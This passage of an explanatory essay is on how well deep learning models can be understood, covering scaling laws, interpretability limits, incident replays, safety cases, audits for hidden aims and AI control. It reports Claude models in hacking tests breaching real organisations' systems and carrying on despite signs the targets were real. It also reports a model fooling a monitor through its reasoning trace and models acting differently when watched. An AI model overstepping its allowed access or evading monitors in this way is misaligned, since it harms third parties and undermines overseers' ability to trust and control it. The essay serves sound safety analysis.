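Here C is the amount of computing power, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%.

Another regularity is called the edge of stability. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that are meant to reduce the error, like a walker going downhill. In a valley with a simple curved floor, let *x* be the distance from the bottom, λ the sharpness of the curve, and η the step size. Each step changes the distance to

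x′ = (1 − ηλ)x

If the sharpness λ is more than 2/η, where η is the step size, the walker overshoots so far that she ends up higher on the other side. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. Each step multiplies her distance from the bottom by 0.9 if the sharpness is 19, and by 1.1 if it is 21. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the sharpness often rises to about the limit and hovers there while the error continues to fall, although one might expect training either to stay well below the limit or to break down above it.

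Simon and colleagues also cite simplified networks whose learning they can solve exactly, and limits such as infinite width, which serve much the same purpose as the idealisations behind the gas law. They list training settings that researchers can choose on a small model and transfer to a large one. They also note that different networks often learn similar representations, which could mean that an explanation of one model will apply to others.

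Regularities such as scaling laws explain little about why a model behaves as it does in a particular case. A scaling law might let a bank's engineers predict a lending model's average error before they train it, but not whether the model will use postcodes. Averages are usually enough for physicists, who rarely care what any one molecule is doing, but an applicant who is refused a loan cares about that one decision.

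Simon and colleagues say that a theory of deep learning should describe coarse statistics rather than everything, and they expect it to support mechanistic interpretability as physics supports biology. They also want its limits to be taught along with it. But they admit that the understanding of deep learning is still primitive and that theory has little effect on developers' daily work. Interpretability is at an early stage too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "pre-paradigmatic" because researchers have many interesting results but no agreed framework for them.

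### Objects that change and may have read the paper

AI researchers have less time to study a model than most natural scientists have to study their subjects. A biologist who spends ten years on how nerve cells signal can expect them to work the same way when she finishes, but a language model may be out of use before anyone has checked the first paper about it. A model's stored weights do not change, so researchers can return to an old model if its developer keeps it and gives them access. But METR's investigators could not rerun the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

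If different models learn similar representations, a study of one may remain useful for years. But networks with slightly different designs can learn different methods even for a task as simple as modular addition, so researchers have to check each time whether a finding carries over to another model.

A model may also have learned about research on models like it. Developers train models on text from the internet, where researchers publish their papers and often their tests. If a future model is trained on Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it might describe Haiku's method when asked how it adds, whether or not it uses that method itself. Its answer would sound much better informed than Haiku's claim that it carried the 1, but it would be no better as evidence, and researchers would still have to look at the activations.

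Steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a model can behave differently because it is being watched, whereas a storm does not change when a meteorologist observes it. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use therefore also have to find out how it interprets the test. Psychologists have a similar problem with volunteers who have read about an experiment, so they often hide its purpose.

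### Four objects compared

The table compares a large language model with three things that people usually think scientists or engineers understand better.

| | AI model | Brain | Weather | Engineered bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete for developers, often poor for outsiders | Small parts at a time, with strict limits on experiments | Measurements from scattered places, and no reruns | Plans, material tests, sensors and trial loads |
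| Stability | Fixed weights, but a new model within months | Changes as it learns, but anatomy stays much the same for generations | Changes by the hour, but the physics does not | Ages slowly, and inspectors can follow the changes |
| General laws | Some for average results of training, few for particular behaviours | Good ones for signals in single neurons, few for thought | Well-established physics of air, heat and water | Well-established mechanics, with known limits for familiar designs |
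| Record of prediction | Good for average error, uneven for behaviour in new situations | Good for some reflexes and injuries, poor for most decisions | Checked daily, and useful for about a week ahead | Very good for familiar designs, less so for new ones |

Weather forecasters know the relevant physics but cannot measure the air exactly, and small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. AI researchers are in almost the opposite position, because they can measure everything in a model but have few laws that would let them predict its behaviour without running it. Forecasters also find out every day whether they were right, and over the years they have learned how far ahead to trust a forecast.

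It is much more reasonable to ask for simplified explanations of a language model that predict new cases and have known limits than to demand a complete account from the weights up. A complete account would be a higher standard than we apply to brains or the weather. Engineers already have to give explanations with known limits when they design a bridge, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed after its designers misjudged the limits of the theory they used.

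## How much understanding is enough to rely on a system

How much understanding of a system is enough depends on who needs it and for what. A driver can cross a bridge safely if she knows its weight limit. The engineer who set the limit had to know how the bridge carries a load, and someone investigating a collapse has to find out which part failed first.

Kästner and Crook similarly treat an AI model's opacity as relative to a person's interests and prior knowledge, so a model can be clear enough for a customer but too opaque for a safety inspector. Someone might want to understand a model to contest one of its decisions, find the cause of an incident, approve its release, or rule out that it has a hidden aim. These tasks get harder in roughly that order.

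### Contesting one decision

An applicant refused by a bank's model needs to know which factors decided her case. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions because the law requires those decisions to be explainable.

An explanation for a rejected loan applicant can be very narrow. Suppose the bank correctly tells her that it would have lent to her if she had owed £3,000 less. She can use this without knowing anything about circuits or whether it holds for anyone else. But it may also be true that the bank would have lent to her, with the same debts, if she had lived at a different address, and the bank can choose which explanation to give her. To contest the decision, she has to be able to ask her own what-if questions and have someone independent check the answers. To show that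 the bank discriminates, she would need results for many applicants, which a regulator can demand but she cannot.

The bank employee who supervises the lending model needs different knowledge. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the overseer of a high-risk system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to be able to intervene in its operation. (According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.) Kästner and Crook argue that such oversight requires detailed, general knowledge of how the trained system is organised. That seems too strong, because doctors know a good deal about the limits of lithium without knowing how it works. A supervisor could likewise learn many of the model's limits from tests, though she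 would have less warning of limits that nobody had tested for.

### Finding the cause of an incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models taking hacking tests had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Understanding that error does not require interpretability, but it is harder to say why the models carried on when there were signs that their targets were real.

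Anthropic first said the models believed the targets were part of a simulation, because their reasoning traces regularly included that claim. In September it withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment, which also added a fourth incident. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

The new assessment relies partly on replays. Investigators take the record of an incident up to some point, change one thing in it, let the model continue many times, and count how often it takes the harmful action. If the unedited record gives a different count, the change probably caused the difference.

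The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Investigators replayed the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding evidence that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because the model's behaviour stayed the same when its stated belief changed. The explanation may still be partly right, because bluntly telling the model that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from pursuing that plan against the target. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

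In another set of replays, investigators reminded the model which systems its task covered. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction. If that is right, engineers can plan for the possibility that a rule stated once at the start of a long task will lose its effect.

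Replays can also correct a record that makes a model look more restrained than it is. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When investigators replayed up to ten further actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases, and it never stopped if they replaced the name with an invented one. Recognising the company made a difference, but the model would usually have continued anyway.

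Anthropic is careful about how much this proves. A replay cannot reproduce the original environment exactly, and a model may misbehave during a replay partly because the record already shows it misbehaving. AI graders did most of the counting. Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and the models' answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because Anthropic had just withdrawn a conclusion based on traces. The comparisons between replays seem more reliable, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict about both versions.

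The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), Anthropic's natural language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text did not suggest this. Anthropic says only that such findings "weakly" suggest that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic has also tested how well its interpretability tools help someone predict which features of a prompt drive a behaviour. The tools' outputs almost never stated the causal connection, so the reader had to infer it, and some outputs were misleading. Investigators can use a description to form a suspicion, but they need something like a replay to test it.

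Nobody has found a single root cause. The best clue comes from comparing Mythos 5 with another version trained from the same starting point, but with more exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. AI graders scored both versions on explaining away inconvenient evidence, from 1 (best) to 10. The version with more exercises averaged about 2.8, and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks that leaving such exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake and probably contributed to its behaviour.

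This may be enough for Anthropic's engineers to act on. They can close the internet connection, block attempts to leave a test, and change the training. The organisations whose systems the models entered would reasonably want to know whether the next model will do the same, but they cannot run replays themselves and have to rely on someone who can. That is one reason it matters that Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate independently.

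### The drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

People who approve a release often have to rely on signs of danger because they cannot wait for harm to occur. Doctors did the same with heart patients in the 1980s. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and cardiologists knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they knew that the drugs worked by blocking the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. Many doctors therefore prescribed the drugs to prevent sudden death.

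The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether the drugs saved lives. Every patient tried a drug first, and only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to a placebo. Some doctors thought withholding the drugs was unethical.

In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. Their final report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, gives the deaths over an average of ten months of follow-up.

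| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo. The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

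The doctors could predict how the drugs would affect the extra heartbeats, and they had deliberately produced that effect in every patient in the main comparison. They also knew part of the mechanism. But they did not know whether the extra beats caused the deaths or were only a sign of a damaged heart, or what else the drugs would do in such a heart. The usual explanation now is that the drugs slow electrical signals, which in damaged muscle can set off the rhythms the doctors were trying to prevent.

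The case is a problem for anyone satisfied with a partial mechanism, or with successful prediction and control of a single measure. It favours judging by results, as long as they are the right ones. Doctors had an excellent record of suppressing extra heartbeats, but only counting deaths showed that this record was irrelevant.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. If engineers train a model until a probe for deception stops responding, they still need evidence that the probe's signal is connected with deception after that training, and that the training didn't cause a worse problem. The outcome they care about is harder to count than the doctors' was, because they can count small lies but can't run a trial in which the outcome is a catastrophe.

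### Arguing that a release is safe

A developer that cannot test the worst outcomes directly has to argue from the evidence it has. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The people who approve the release need to understand how the evidence is supposed to support the conclusion, and how the conclusion would be affected if some of that evidence were wrong, but they don't need to understand every mechanism in the model.

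Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) takes this form when it considers whether a model might sabotage the company's work. It begins with what to expect before examining the model, based on earlier models and on what training rewards. It then gives the results of Anthropic's own assessment, including a claim that the model has no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals.

Such an argument needs critics who know enough to find its weak points. In another exercise on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic had an internal team and METR review its argument, and gave both evidence that it did not publish. Both agreed with its overall assessment of the risk but doubted parts of the reasoning and evidence. A member of the public who relies on the conclusion is therefore relying on the reviewers' understanding. Most of us rely on bridges in the same way. This works if the reviewers are competent, have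 access to the evidence they need, and are free to reject the argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training the most advanced models. These are harder to make than safety cases for a release because there is no finished model to examine yet. The developer has to base the argument on smaller models and on how well it can watch and contain the new one.

OpenAI had already faced such a decision in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that the Hugging Face attack, and early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it would delay its largest planned run while it trained and tested on a smaller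 scale to establish "more evidence of alignment". The quoted phrase doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A good safety case would have to specify the amount, and outsiders could then object that it was too small or that a small model was a poor guide to a large one.

### Finding a hidden aim and ruling one out

Part of any such case is the claim that the model is not secretly pursuing an aim of its own. It is much easier to show that a hidden aim is present than that it is absent. Suppose engineers find a circuit that makes a model hide its mistakes from its supervisors. When they ablate the circuit, the hiding stops, and when they activate it on harmless tasks, the hiding returns. They have good evidence of something dangerous even if they understand nothing else about the model. But if they instead search a tenth of the model and find no such circuit, they have learned very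 little about the other nine-tenths.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks how researchers could know that they hadn't missed deception in a model, and whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested that the deception could be in the 10% or 1% they didn't understand. Even these percentages may be too simple a measure, because an aim, like the chess program's habit with its queen, may not be in any one part.

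One commenter on Nanda's post replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from only the parts they understood, and would not need to search the rest for a hidden aim. Another commenter answered that this is a distant prospect, because existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they cover.

An audit that covers only part of the ground can still be worth a good deal. Suppose that 5% of models of a certain kind have a hidden aim, that an audit finds the aim in 75% of those models, and that it raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a model has a hidden aim after a clean audit is

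(0.05 × 0.25) ÷ (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 1.3%

The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 models, along with what happens if auditors examine the models that passed a second time.

| | Models with a hidden aim | Models without one | Share with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| First audit raises an alarm | 375 | 190 | 66% |
| First audit is clean | 125 | 9,310 | 1.3% |
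| Second, independent audit is also clean | 31 | 9,124 | 0.3% |
| Second audit with the same blind spots is also clean | 125 | 9,310 | 1.3% |

About a third of the alarms are false, so an alarm is far from proof. But engineers can confirm or dismiss it by intervening on whatever the auditors found. After a clean audit, they have nothing specific to test and can only audit again, which helps only if the new audit could catch what the old one missed.

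Independent checks on a system are hard to arrange. When Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning trace led it to treat everything as simulated. With the trace removed, it flagged about 50%. A second monitor that read the same trace might well have made the same mistake, in which case two clean reports would have been little stronger evidence than one.

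The 75% is also hard to establish. The obvious method is to plant aims in models and count how many the auditors find, as in the experiment with the chocolate recipes. Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) tested whether the company's audits would catch models trained to sabotage it openly. A model that hid its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch. In the later experiments with natural language autoencoders, AI auditors found a planted goal in at most 15% of attempts. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the probability only from 5% to about 4.4%. Anthropic's real audits before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's.

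People can also start from different probabilities. Someone who thinks 20% of such models have a hidden aim would still put the chance at 6% after the same clean audit. She and a colleague who started at 5% could disagree about whether to release the model even if they agreed completely about the audit.

### What Amodei and Nanda expect

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and ways around its safeguards. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach that point within 5 to 10 years. At the time, Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

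He argues for looking inside because a deceptive model's behaviour can't be trusted, just as you wouldn't learn whether a man is a terrorist by asking him. This is a strong argument, because if a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test that people can run, no further test of that sort will tell them apart. A single clean result from a scan that found 99% of hidden aims, with the same 2% of false alarms, would also lower the probability of a hidden aim from 5% to about 0.05%.

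Amodei compares using the scan to a doctor diagnosing a disease with an MRI, prescribing a drug, and then using another MRI to see whether the drug is working. The heart trial shows how this could go wrong. Those doctors also had recordings from before and after treatment, and the recordings improved while more of the patients died. Using a scan this way is safe only if a model that looks better on it is actually better, and that needs separate evidence.

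Nanda used to agree that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor testing a model's behaviour will provide them for systems far more intelligent than people. He says high reliability might mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepts that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, but objects that people who make this point often forget to hold interpretability to the same standard, even though superposition and errors in its tools are equally serious problems. In reply to a comment, he wrote that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

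He still thinks interpretability is useful. He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and in his post he values it as a source of evidence that is not closely correlated with the others. Suppose the invented audit is followed by a second method that finds only 40% of hidden aims, but whose misses are independent of the first method's. A clean result from the second method would lower the probability of a hidden aim from 1.3% to about 0.8%, whereas repeating the first audit would not lower it at all.

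The two men disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei promises to find most problems, not all of them, and says that success is not all-or-nothing. Nanda edited his post after noticing that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path. They now mostly disagree about how good the tools will become, and Nanda admits that his forecast could be wrong, particularly if AI systems start doing the research. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 fits Nanda's view better so far, because its tools added something to the investigation but no one could have relied on them alone.

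### Relying on a model less

Whether a 1.3% chance of a hidden aim is low enough depends on how much damage the model could do. Suppose a model with a hidden aim would certainly cost a company £10 million. After one clean audit, the expected loss is about £130,000. If a second, independent audit were also clean, the expected loss would fall to about a quarter of that. The company could instead reduce it to about £1,300, without learning anything more about the model, by restricting the model's access so that it could do at most £100,000 of damage.

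Researchers in AI control usually assume that a model might be deceptive and that nobody will detect the deception, so they try to limit the harm the model could do. These limits often make the model less useful. A company that wants an agent to run its computer systems, for example, has to give it access to them, and the agent could misuse that access.

The restrictions also have to work, and in Anthropic's hacking tests they did not. A company that relies on restrictions still has to understand its computer network thoroughly, but engineers designed that network and can inspect it.
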